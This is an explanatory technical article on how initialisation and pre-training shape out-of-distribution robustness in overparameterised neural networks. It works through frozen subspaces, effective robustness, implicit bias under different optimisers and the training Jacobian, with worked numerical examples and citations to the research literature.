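# How pre-training and initialisation affect out-of-distribution robustness in overparameterised neural networks

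## Why can the starting point of training matter after training has finished?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". The output also depends on the network's parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to make the outputs match the known answers for a set of examples. A loss function measures the mismatch as a single number, and the usual training method, gradient descent, lowers it in small steps. Each step calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss.

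A network's initialisation is the set of parameter values from which gradient descent starts. Training from scratch starts from random values, while fine-tuning starts from the values of a pre-trained network and continues training on a narrower task. Pre-training is the earlier stage of training, on broad data.

If the loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, well-tuned gradient descent ends there from any start, so the starting values affect only how long training takes. The loss of a large neural network usually doesn't have this shape, so the starting values can also affect the result. The reason can be explained with school algebra.

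### One equation, two unknowns

A network is overparameterised when it has enough free parameters that many different settings fit the training data equally well. The smallest example has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from an input (x₁, x₂). Suppose the only training example has input (1, 1) and correct output 2. The network fits this example when w₁ + w₂ = 2. This is one equation in two unknowns, so every point on a line solves it, including (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1).

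Which of these does gradient descent reach? The squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Its slope is the same for both parameters, so every step moves w₁ and w₂ by the same amount. Their sum changes until it equals 2, while their difference never changes at all. Two different starts therefore end at two different solutions:

| Start | End | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (2, 2) | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (1, −1) |
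|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | (3, −1) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Both solutions fit the training example exactly. They also agree on (2, 2), which is a multiple of the training input and so lies in the training subspace, the set of all linear combinations of the training inputs. They disagree on the other two inputs only because training started from different points. Raising w₁ while lowering w₂ by the same amount moves the parameters along an unconstrained direction, which is a direction in parameter space where changes leave the outputs on the training data the same.

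The same thing happens in any number of dimensions when the loss is quadratic. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) works through the case with infinitely small steps. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ, the distance from the minimum after time t is e^(−λt) times the starting distance. Any positive curvature shrinks that distance towards zero, but when the curvature is zero the factor is always 1, so the starting value never changes. Training from each start in the table also ends at the nearest point on the line of solutions. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) states the general version for linearised models, and *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) writes the final solution of overparameterised linear regression as an explicit function of the initial guess.

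For real networks the line becomes a surface of very high dimension. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, considered a smooth network with n parameters and d training examples, each with a single number as its answer. The paper proved that the network's perfect solutions, if it has any, form a set of dimension n − d, though this may require an arbitrarily small change to the data. With two parameters and one example, the dimension is one, which gives the line above. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, it is 950,000. The theorem does not establish which solution training reaches, or whether the solutions behave differently outside the training set.

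Measurements on trained networks fit this picture only approximately, because directions in real networks are nearly flat but rarely exactly flat. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers of different widths and estimated the share of parameter directions along which a small step barely changes the outputs. The share grew with width and shrank as the number of image classes rose. Even the smallest network on the hardest task had a large share of these directions.

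### Features, head and two ways to reuse them

Pre-training matters in this setting because it changes where on that surface a later training run ends. To describe how, we can split a network into its features and its head. The features are the network's internal representation of an input, a list of numbers that might encode edges, textures or the presence of fur. The head is the last layer, which turns the features into an output. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) write the network as f(x) = vᵀg(x), where g(x) is the features and v is the weights of the head.

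A new task usually needs a new head because its labels differ from those of pre-training. A "pre-trained" starting point therefore often combines pre-trained features with a randomly initialised head. Linear probing trains only this head and keeps the features fixed. Fine-tuning, unless otherwise specified, updates all the parameters.

Kumar and colleagues observe that fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss on the same data and differ only in their starting values. Yet they produce different results. In one example they cite, pre-training raised the accuracy of a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, from 94% to 98%. A theory based only on the loss and its lowest points cannot explain this difference, so initialisation needs a theory of its own.

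### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

That 98% is an in-distribution (ID) figure, because the test photographs come from the same distribution as the task's training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. A pre-trained network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 82% when Kumar and colleagues tested it on STL, a similar collection.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift, using photographs of cats and dogs as an example. Suppose 90% of the cats in the training data appear indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, and in use the proportions are reversed. This is an in-support shift, because every combination of animal and setting appeared in training and only the frequencies have changed. A model can still fail badly under it, for instance if it relies on sofas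 and lawns to identify the animal. Now suppose instead that all the training photographs were taken by day and the model has to work at night. This is an out-of-support shift, because the training distribution could not reasonably produce night-time images.

Applying the word "reasonably" takes judgement because many natural shifts are mixed. In a shift from photographs to sketches, for example, a few sketches look nearly photographic and most do not. "Out-of-support" also differs from "outside the training subspace". In the two-parameter example, an input of (50, 50) might lie far beyond anything in the training distribution, yet both solutions still return 100 for it. This difference is harmless in a linear model as long as one keeps it in mind, but it is larger in a deep network.

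### Effective robustness

Raw OOD accuracy is a poor guide to how robust a model is, since a model that is better at a task tends to be better on every version of it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two hypothetical models. The first has 80% accuracy on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and the second has 90% and 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points from the standard test, while the first model's drops by only 5.

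Their remedy starts from an empirical regularity. Across a testbed of 204 models trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy well on several natural shifts, and most models lay close to one trend. Effective robustness is the height of a model above that trend:

effective robustness = (OOD accuracy) − β(ID accuracy)

Here β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. Suppose a model has 75% ID accuracy, for which the trend predicts 60% OOD accuracy, and the model in fact reaches 67%. Its effective robustness is 7 points. A stronger model might reach 70% OOD where the trend predicts 71%, and then its effective robustness is −1 point although it gets more of the shifted images right. (In practice researchers fit the trend as a straight line after a transformation such as log(a/(1 − a)), where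 a is the accuracy, because the points line up better on that scale.)

Effective robustness is useful for studying initialisation because, if the trend comes from models trained from scratch, a fine-tuned model's height above it shows what pre-training contributed beyond a general gain in accuracy. But a model with higher effective robustness is not always better, so Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes, and ask that a useful intervention improve both. For example, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found that the effective robustness of pre-trained image classifiers peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined, even though the later versions were better choices for deployment because ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising.

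The measure also needs a trend to exist, and *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) stresses that not every shift has one. Small adversarial changes to an image, made to fool a classifier, are a clear exception. The measure also requires agreement on which test set counts as ID. The original version uses a single ID test set, but when two models are trained on different photo collections, a test set that is ID for one is not ID for the other. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses this limitation.

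### Input directions and parameter directions

The phrase "the data leave some directions open" can refer to input directions or parameter directions. An input direction is a way inputs can vary, such as in the brightness of one pixel. It is absent from the data if no training input has any component along it. A parameter direction is a way the network's parameters can change. It is unconstrained if such a change does not affect the network's outputs on the training data.

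In a linear model, the parameter changes that leave the training outputs unchanged are the same vectors as the input directions missing from the training data. Each parameter multiplies one input coordinate, so parameter vectors and input vectors have the same number of entries. Changing the parameters by a vector u changes the output on an input x by u·x, which is zero on all the training data exactly when u is at right angles to the training subspace. In the example above, adding u = (1, −1) to the parameters doesn't change the output on the training input, and u is also the input direction that the data never contained. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove the matching result that a simple linear classifier's initial weights affect its behaviour outside the training subspace but not inside it.

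In a deep network, unconstrained parameter directions no longer match missing input directions one to one, if only because the network has different numbers of parameters and inputs. Belrose and Scherlis mostly worked with a small network that takes 8-by-8-pixel images of digits as input, so it has 64 input directions, but it has 4,810 parameters. Some of its unconstrained parameter directions could still result from a missing input direction. If one pixel were blank in every training image, the 64 weights from that pixel to the hidden layer would never receive a gradient and would keep their starting values. Other unconstrained parameter directions may have nothing to do with missing inputs.

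A network with one input and two parameters in sequence computes b·a·x. Suppose it has one training example, in which x = 1 should give 6. This example covers the only input direction, but every pair with ab = 6 fits it, including (2, 3) and (1, 6), and the starting values determine which pair training reaches. The choice of pair does not affect the network's output, because all such pairs compute 6x on every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many parameter changes in realistic networks that likewise leave the output the same. One example is swapping two hidden units along with their connections. Another, in a network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, is doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it.

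A ReLU unit added to such a network might compute max(0, x − 10) and contribute c times that value to the output. If all training inputs lie between −1 and 1, the unit outputs zero on every one of them, so c receives no gradient and keeps its starting value. At x = 12, the unit adds 2c to the network's output. As before, no input direction was missing from the data, but here the leftover value affects the output, though only outside the support of the training data. Zhao and colleagues use the term data-dependent symmetries for parameter changes that preserve the outputs on a particular batch of data but not necessarily on other inputs. Belrose and Scherlis found something similar in their trained digit network, where some parameter changes had virtually no effect on ordinary test digits but a clear effect on images of pure noise. Knowing that a starting value has survived training therefore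 doesn't show whether it is irrelevant on all inputs or only on familiar ones.

Where the starting point does matter, what survives of it can help or harm predictions on unfamiliar inputs. In the two-parameter model, if the true rule is 3x₁ − x₂, the run that began at (4, 0) is right everywhere and the run that began at (0, 0) is wrong on (1, 0). If the true rule is x₁ + x₂, the run from (0, 0) is right everywhere and the run from (4, 0) is wrong on (1, 0). Both rules give 2 on the only training example, so the training data cannot show which starting point is better. Pre-training relies on the assumption that broad data will have moved the starting point closer to the true rule in the directions the new task leaves open, whereas a random start has no such evidence behind it. Even when that assumption holds, fine-tuning can undermine the benefit. Kumar and colleagues show that it can change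 the features of inputs that resemble the training data while leaving the features of other inputs nearly as they were, and the head then fits the first group at the expense of the second.

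## Which starting values survive in a linear model?

When plain gradient descent trains a linear model on squared loss, the part of the starting weights orthogonal to the training inputs never changes. The proof takes a few lines, and weight decay, Adam and other departures from this setup each break a particular step of it.

### The proof for squared loss

Let the model compute w·x, where w is the vector of weights and x is an input, and let the training examples be (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). The loss is

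L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its gradient, the vector of slopes, is

∇L(w) = Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Each bracket is a single number, the model's current error on example i. The gradient is therefore a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by a number, so it lies in the training subspace. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient at every step, so the total change in the weights also lies in the training subspace. The starting weights are the sum of a component inside this subspace and a component at right angles to it. Gradient descent can change only the first component, so the second keeps its starting value exactly, however long training runs.

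The same fact determines which solution training reaches. Call that solution ŵ, and let w′ be any other weights that fit the data. Both give the same output on every training input, so their difference is at right angles to the training subspace. The path from the starting weights w_init to ŵ lies inside the subspace. These two displacements form a right angle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖w′ − w_init‖² = ‖ŵ − w_init‖² + ‖w′ − ŵ‖²

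where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. No other solution is as close to the start as ŵ. If training starts from zero, ŵ is the shortest weight vector that fits the data, which theorists call the minimum-norm solution.

### A two-weight example

Suppose the only training input is (1, 0), with target 2, and the true weights are (2, 1). The gradient is (w₁ − 2)·(1, 0). Its second entry is always zero, so training moves w₁ to 2 and leaves w₂ at its starting value. For the test input (1, 1), the true output is 3, and the trained model predicts 2 + w₂.

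| Start | Second weight, before and after training | Prediction on (1, 1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 1.5 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Random | −0.8 | 1.2 | −1.8 |

All three models have zero training error and return 6 on the input (3, 0). The pre-trained start does best on (1, 1) because its inherited weight of 1.5 is closer to the true value of 1 than zero is. Any inherited weight between 0 and 2 would beat the zero start, but 2.5 would do worse.

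The error on (1, 1) is w₂ − 1. If w₂ starts at a random value with mean zero and variance s², the average squared error is 1 + s², compared with 1 for the zero start. A draw close to 1, such as 0.9, gives a small error, but on average a random start adds its variance to the squared error. On an input (1, c), the error is c(w₂ − 1), which grows in proportion to c, the input's extent along the missing direction.

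### The same result for classification

Classifiers usually train on logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y w·x)), where the label y is +1 or −1. The loss is small when w·x has the correct sign and a large size. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on this loss, with a suitable learning rate, converges to

ŵ = w*_ref + proj(w_init)

where w*_ref lies in the training subspace and depends only on the training data, and proj(w_init) is the component of the starting weights at right angles to that subspace. They make two assumptions. The training inputs must lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the input space, and the loss must have a minimum.

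The proof first shows that training doesn't change the component of w_init at right angles to the subspace. The gradient is again a sum of training inputs multiplied by coefficients, which depend on w only through the outputs w·xᵢ. Adding a vector at right angles to all the inputs therefore changes neither the outputs nor the gradient. So a run from w_init takes the same steps as a run from its component inside the subspace, and the two runs always differ by the same fixed vector. The proof then shows that every run inside the subspace ends at the same point, because the loss curves upwards in every direction there and so has only one minimum, w*_ref. Adding the fixed vector to w*_ref gives the formula.

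Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this theorem to propose that pre-training helps only with out-of-support shifts, and they then test the idea on images. The idea is broader than the theorem and needs separate evidence, because an out-of-support input can still lie in the training subspace. For example, a large enough set of daytime photographs could span the whole space of pixel values. By the theorem, the starting weights would then have no effect on the model's predictions, even for photographs taken at night.

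### The frozen subspace

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, calculated how much error the surviving weights cause in a linear "student" with N weights that learns from P examples. A linear "teacher" with random weights produces the answers, plus some noise. They followed the gap between teacher and student separately along each principal direction of the training inputs. Without noise, the gap along direction i shrinks by a factor of e^(−λᵢt/τ) after training time t, which is the exponential factor that Belrose and Scherlis give for a quadratic loss. Here λᵢ measures how much the training inputs vary along that direction, and τ is a constant inversely proportional to the learning rate. Advani and Saxe call the space of all directions with λᵢ = 0 the frozen subspace. When there are fewer examples than weights, it makes up a fraction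 1 − P/N of all directions.

Frozen weights can cause errors even when the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, because a small training sample does not cover every direction that the distribution does. A distribution shift increases these errors if it makes the inputs vary more along the frozen directions, and reduces them if it makes the inputs vary less.

With little noise and fewer examples than weights, the test error is approximately

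(σ₀² + σ_w²)(1 − P/N) + σ_ε²

where σ₀² is the variance of the student's starting weights, σ_w² that of the teacher's weights, and σ_ε² that of the noise. Take half as many examples as weights, set σ_w² to 1 and ignore the noise. A zero start gives an error of 0.5. Starting weights as large as the teacher's double it to 1, and weights three times as large raise it to 5. With exactly as many examples as weights, the error still grows with the scale of the start, but only as a square root. With more examples than weights, the dependence disappears. Advani and Saxe conclude that a large model with limited data needs small initial weights.

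That advice assumes the starting weights are unrelated to the teacher's, which is why the two variances add. Pre-training aims to make them related. Suppose the pre-trained weights have the same variance as the teacher's and a correlation of ρ with them. The average squared gap along a frozen direction is then 2(1 − ρ)σ_w², compared with σ_w² for a zero start. In this model, pre-trained weights of that size do better than a zero start only if ρ is above one half, so pre-training on a weakly related task can make a model perform worse than starting from zero.

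Real data rarely lack a direction entirely, since faint noise in every pixel makes each λᵢ positive once there are enough examples. The starting weights can still matter, though, because the decay is slow when λ is small. At t = 100τ, almost none of the original gap remains in a direction with λ = 1, but 37% remains in one with λ = 0.01. Learning a direction with small λ fully isn't always desirable either, because label noise then adds an average squared error of σ_ε²/λ to the weight. With σ_ε² = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, that error is 10, while keeping a pre-trained weight that was off by 0.5 would give a squared error of only 0.25.

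### Does adding parameters make this worse?

In the linear model, each extra weight comes with an extra input coordinate, so adding weights at a fixed number of examples increases the frozen fraction. But a network can also grow while its inputs stay the same. The best-understood model of that case is random-feature regression, in which the first layer has fixed random weights and only the head is trained.

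Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, calculated the exact error of this model under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers does not. Their inputs are Gaussian, the true rule is linear with noise, and the numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden units all grow towards infinity in fixed proportions. A shift counts as harder if the test inputs vary relatively more along directions in which the training inputs varied little. This is because, in ordinary linear regression with more examples than weights, the error is proportional to the average of rᵢ/λᵢ, where λᵢ and rᵢ are the variances of the training and test inputs along direction i. The ratio is large when the test inputs vary strongly along a direction in which the training inputs barely vary.

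When there are more hidden units than examples, adding hidden units never increases the error on the shifted data or the gap between shifted and unshifted error. The error peaks when the number of hidden units equals the number of examples, so a network that grows past this point first gets worse and then better. However, if the shift also changes the overall scale of the inputs, the bias, which is the error of the average prediction, can rise and fall as parameters are added. This exception may not matter much in practice, because preprocessing often standardises scale.

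This is consistent with the frozen-subspace result, because Tripuraneni and colleagues' model has no leftover random head weights. They compute the head directly by regularised regression, and in the limit of no regularisation their formula gives the minimum-norm fit, which gradient descent reaches from a head of zeros. Advani and Saxe point out that a hidden layer with more units than there are examples has its own frozen subspace, with one dimension for each excess unit. If the head starts at random, its components in that subspace keep their random values. So in this setting, excess parameters can do harm only through the values left in them. The theory also assumes that the training distribution varies along every direction, so the theorem does not cover a shift to a direction in which the training distribution has no variation.

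### A wide network near its starting point

A deep network is not linear in its parameters, but over short distances it nearly is. Write f(x, θ) for the network's output on input x with parameters θ, and θ₀ for the parameters at the start. When θ is close to θ₀,

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f(x, θ₀) lists the slope of the output with respect to each parameter. This is a linear model in which the parameter change θ − θ₀ replaces the weights and the slope vector replaces the input. The earlier proof carries over: every step lies in the span of the training examples' slope vectors, and training reaches the fit nearest to θ₀. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, prove this for the linearised model, which closely tracks sufficiently wide networks under suitable scaling. They also show that squared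 loss isn't essential. Other smooth regression losses whose slope is zero only at an exact fit lead to the same final function.

In terms of outputs, the result is

f_final(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

The symbols have these meanings:

- f₀(x) is the network's output on x before training, and f_final(x) is its output afterwards.
- X is the list of n training inputs and y is the list of their correct answers, so y − f₀(X) lists the training residuals, the errors that the untrained network makes.
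- k(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ₀)·∇f(x′, θ₀) is the kernel, which measures how far a step that changes the output on x′ also changes the output on x.
- k(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and each training input, and K is the n-by-n table of kernel values among the training inputs. Multiplying by the inverse, K⁻¹, accounts for the overlap between examples.

The two-weight example is a special case with k(x, x′) = x·x′. With starting weights (0.4, 1.5), the initial output is 1.9 on the test input (1, 1) and 0.4 on the training input, which leaves a residual of 1.6. The kernel between the two inputs is 1, and K is also 1. The final output on the test input is therefore 1.9 + 1.6 = 3.5, as before.

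The correction cancels the residual exactly on training inputs. It is zero on any input whose kernel values with all the training inputs are zero, so the network's output there is the same as before training. Most inputs fall between these extremes. Zhang and colleagues rearrange the formula to show that the final function equals the one a zero-output start would have reached, plus the difference between f₀ and the network's best reconstruction of f₀ from f₀'s values at the training inputs. If f₀ is random with mean zero, this difference adds to the expected squared error, as s² did in the two-weight example. Zhang and colleagues propose an initialisation that sets f₀ to zero without changing the kernel, and report that it improved generalisation and sped up training in ordinary networks too.

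Initialisation therefore enters the formula twice, through f₀ and through the kernel. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* shows both roles in a network with one input and a wide hidden layer of ReLU units. Apart from a straight-line adjustment to the data, the change that training makes to f₀ is close to the smoothest curve through the residuals, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the width. The distribution of the random starting weights determines how smoothness is measured. Some uniform distributions penalise curvature equally everywhere and give an ordinary cubic spline, while Gaussian ones penalise it more heavily away from zero. Any wiggles in f₀ between the training points remain in the final function, because the smoothness condition applies only to the change. The one-input theorem covers only inputs between the smallest and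 largest training inputs, so it does not describe extrapolation.

For a fine-tuned network, θ₀ is the pre-trained parameters, so both f₀ and the kernel can contain useful information from pre-training. But if the network has a new random head, f₀ is a random function of good features. The formula holds only while the parameters stay close enough to θ₀ for the slopes to remain constant, which is a strong condition for a network that learns new features.

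### Weight decay and early stopping

Weight decay adds a penalty (γ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. The gradient of this penalty is γw, which need not lie in the training subspace. With learning rate η, each step multiplies the component of w orthogonal to that subspace by 1 − ηγ.

If ηγ is 0.0001, the inherited weight of 1.5 in the two-weight example falls to about 0.55 after 10,000 steps. Ignoring the slight shrinkage of w₁, the prediction on (1, 1) starts at 3.5, passes through the correct value of 3 after roughly 4,000 steps, and reaches about 2.55 after 10,000. With enough further training it approaches 2, the prediction of a zero start. It passes through the correct value only by coincidence, since the training data don't show when the decay should stop.

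This shrinkage is desirable when the starting weights are random. In *Minnorm training*, Bansal, Advani and colleagues (2018) treat random weights in the frozen subspace as a source of error to remove. They note that an ordinary penalty also moves the minimum of the training objective, so the model no longer fits its data exactly. They instead minimise the size of the weights while requiring an exact fit. In deep linear networks, this matched the result of deleting the frozen weights. Both methods remove useful pre-trained values along with random starting values, so both would erase the advantage of the start at 1.5.

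Early stopping, by contrast, preserves all of the frozen part of the starting weights, and more of the rest along directions where training is slow. Advani and Saxe found that when weights start at zero, well-timed stopping comes within 3% of the error achieved by the best weight penalty. It works less well when the starting weights are large and random, because training stops before removing them.

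### Momentum, mini-batches and Adam

The squared-loss result also holds for momentum and mini-batch training. Momentum reuses earlier gradients, and mini-batch training computes each gradient from a few examples, but every step is still a weighted sum of training inputs.

Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each coordinate of a step by a running estimate of the size of that coordinate's recent gradients. Suppose the only training input is (2, 1), with target 5, and both weights start at zero. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (2, 1) until they reach (2, 1). The gradient for the first weight is always twice that for the second, but Adam's division removes this factor, so both weights move equally and end at about 1.67. Both solutions fit the training example. On the input (1, −2), which is at right angles to the training input, the gradient descent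 solution outputs 0 and the Adam solution outputs about −1.67.

Adam also preserves part of the starting weights, but a different part from gradient descent. In this example, gradient descent preserves w₁ − 2w₂, whereas Adam preserves w₁ − w₂. This difference does not appear in the original two-weight example, because the second weight's gradient there is exactly zero and stays zero when Adam rescales it. A weight attached to an always-blank pixel therefore keeps its starting value under Adam too, but Adam generally changes combinations of several pixels' weights that gradient descent would preserve.

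In *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, Yoshida and Nitanda (2025) study the general case, in which a matrix P multiplies the gradient of the first layer. Each step is P times a sum of training inputs, so P determines which inputs the model treats as similar. They vary P to favour directions with high or low variance in the data. For a single ReLU unit, they prove that every choice of P reaches the same final loss but makes the unit sensitive to different directions. In their experiments, OOD accuracy improved when P favoured the features that stayed reliable under the shift and suppressed the misleading ones, so rescaling can help or harm depending on the task.

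### Separable data

The second assumption of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, that the logistic loss has a minimum, fails whenever a linear boundary can separate the two classes perfectly. Scaling up a separating w then always reduces the loss, so the weights grow without limit. This is normal in an overparameterised linear model. If the training inputs are linearly independent, as they typically are when there are fewer examples than weights, then for any choice of labels some w fits them. The theorem therefore applies only to less usual datasets, where the inputs don't span every direction but the classes overlap in the directions they do span.

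Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens instead. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ now stands for the maximum-margin vector, whose boundary leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The first term eventually dominates, so the direction of the weights converges to that of ŵ from any start. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) adds detail about the remainder: 

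in that paper's analysis, the part of the weights at right angles to ŵ settles where it minimises an exponential loss on the nearest training examples. Inside the training subspace, then, the data take over from the start.

The original proof still applies outside the training subspace. Each gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the inherited component outside that subspace stays fixed while the component inside it grows. Suppose the input (1, 0) has the label +1 and training starts from (0, 1.5) with a learning rate of 1. The first weight grows roughly as log t, reaching 6.9 after 1,000 steps and 9.2 after 10,000, while the second stays at 1.5. On the input (1, −5) the model's score is w₁ − 7.5, so it predicts −1 after 1,000 steps and +1 after 10,000. On (0, 1) the score is always 1.5, so the starting weights alone determine the class, however long training continues.

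The inherited part therefore shrinks only relative to the rest of the weights, and slowly. When Soudry and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for far longer than usual, the norm of its last-layer weights rose from 13.6 after 50 passes through the training data to 27.5 after 4,000. A component of fixed size would have lost only about half its relative size over that eightyfold increase in training.

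## How much of a real network does training leave where it started?

A linear model has a fixed training subspace, so researchers can work out before training which part of the starting weights will survive. In a deep network, they have to measure what survives, because the subspace isn't fixed: each parameter's effect on the output depends on the other parameters, which change during training. Belrose and Scherlis did this in a network small enough to trace how every starting parameter affects every final one. Training left small changes to the starting parameters almost unaltered along roughly 60% of the directions in parameter space.

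### The training Jacobian

Fix everything about a training run except its starting parameters θ₀. Training is then a function f that turns θ₀ into the final parameters f(θ₀). If the start changes by a small vector δ, the end changes approximately in proportion:

f(θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + Jδ

The matrix J is the training Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in final parameter i per unit change in starting parameter j.

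In the example with two parameters and the single constraint w₁ + w₂ = 2, training takes (w₁, w₂) to (w₁/2 − w₂/2 + 1, w₂/2 − w₁/2 + 1), so the rows of J are (½, −½) and (−½, ½). Multiplying J by (1, −1) gives (1, −1) again, while multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (0, 0). Training therefore preserves any change to the initial weights along (1, −1), the unconstrained direction, and removes any change along (1, 1).

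The factors 1 and 0 are the singular values of J. An N × N matrix has N singular values, each with a starting direction and a final direction. J turns a change along the starting direction into a change along the final one and multiplies its length by the singular value. For a quadratic loss, the singular values are the same factors e^(−λt) that shrink the distance from the minimum, so a direction with curvature λ = 0 has a singular value of exactly 1.

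Negative curvature gives singular values above 1. For example, the earlier network b·a·x has to learn ab = 6, and near (0, 0) its loss curves downwards along the direction (1, 1). Training from (a, b) = (0.01, 0) ends near (2.45, 2.45), and training from (−0.01, 0) ends near (−2.45, −2.45), so a difference of 0.02 grows to about 6.9. Both trained networks still compute 6x on every input. A large singular value therefore shows that training magnifies a change in the initial parameters, but the magnified change may or may not affect the network's outputs.

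### What survived in a small network

Belrose and Scherlis trained their digit classifier, which has one hidden layer of 64 units, for 25 passes through the data, until the training loss was close to zero. The singular values of its training Jacobian fell into three groups:

| Group | Singular values | Approximate number | Small changes to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | Above 1, some by orders of magnitude | 500 | Grow |
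| Bulk | Extremely close to 1 | 3,000 | Pass through almost unaltered |
| Stable | Below 1 | 750 | Shrink |

The numbers add up to less than 4,810 because the groups have no sharp boundaries.

A singular value of 1 means that training preserves the length of a small change to the initial parameters, but not necessarily its direction. In the bulk, the starting and final directions were also nearly identical. A Jacobian close to the identity doesn't prove that the parameters themselves stayed where they started, because training could have shifted every nearby starting point by the same amount. Belrose and Scherlis checked this separately and found that the parameters moved little along the bulk compared with the other directions.

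They also tested how far they could change the initial parameters before the linear approximation failed. They changed them along a randomly chosen bulk direction by amounts from 0.001 to 1,000 and retrained each time. The final parameters changed by almost exactly the predicted amount throughout, with little spillover into other directions. Along the direction with the largest singular value, the approximation broke down for changes between 0.1 and 1.

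The bulks of two networks trained from different random starts overlapped much more than random subspaces of the same size would. Shuffling the training labels also left the bulk largely in place. But when Belrose and Scherlis replaced the training images with white noise, very few singular values were close to 1. So the bulk seems to depend mainly on structure in the inputs. This fits the linear theory, where the training inputs alone determine which directions are frozen.

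As a further check, they confined training to chosen sets of directions. Training within the bulk made no progress unless they allowed about 4,000 dimensions. That is more than the number of singular values close to 1, so some of those dimensions must lie outside the bulk. Training in everything except the bulk worked about as well as ordinary training. About 300 stable directions alone were enough, as were about 1,000 chaotic ones, though the paper's text and figures give somewhat different sizes.

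### The bulk on familiar and unfamiliar images

Belrose and Scherlis tested whether the bulk affects the network's behaviour by moving the trained parameters a distance of 1 along each direction in turn. They measured the resulting change in the predicted probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

On ordinary test digits, moving along the bulk had virtually no effect on the output, while moving along chaotic or stable directions had a noticeable effect. The difference was no longer dramatic on digits with inverted colours, and on white noise the bulk had roughly the same effect as the other directions. So the values that training leaves alone are nearly irrelevant on familiar inputs but can influence the output on very unfamiliar ones.

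A measurement on a randomly initialised network supports this explanation. About 600 parameter directions had almost no effect on its predictions for the test digits, and they overlapped strongly with the bulk that training later produced. For white-noise images there was no such cluster, and the least influential directions overlapped with the bulk no more than random directions would. Gradient descent seems to leave the bulk alone because the loss on digits barely depends on it. But 600 is only a fifth of the 3,000 directions in the bulk, so most of the bulk probably has a weak effect on digit predictions rather than almost none.

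The experiment shows that predictions change, but not that they get worse. White noise has no correct label, and Belrose and Scherlis did not report accuracy on the inverted digits. Both kinds of image are also much further from the training data than sketches or night-time photographs are from daytime photographs. The bulk might have a smaller effect, or none, under natural shifts like these.

Network size also limits this analysis. The number of entries in the training Jacobian is the square of the number of parameters, so a model with a billion parameters would need 10¹⁸ entries. The largest network in the paper is LeNet-5, an early image network with 61,706 parameters. Calculating the singular values of its Jacobian took hundreds of processor-days, and most of the values were again very close to 1. Belrose and Scherlis could not calculate the corresponding directions in time, so they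 did not show that changes to this network's initial parameters kept their direction through training, or that the bulk affected its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

### Larger networks

Experiments on larger networks have to use coarser measures. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on the same CIFAR-10 examples in the same order, with a tiny change to one copy as the only difference. They measured the loss barrier between the trained copies, which is how far the training loss rises on the straight line between their parameters. Changing one copy's weights by 0.01% of their scale at the start of training produced a large barrier, and changing a single weight was enough to make the copies diverge.

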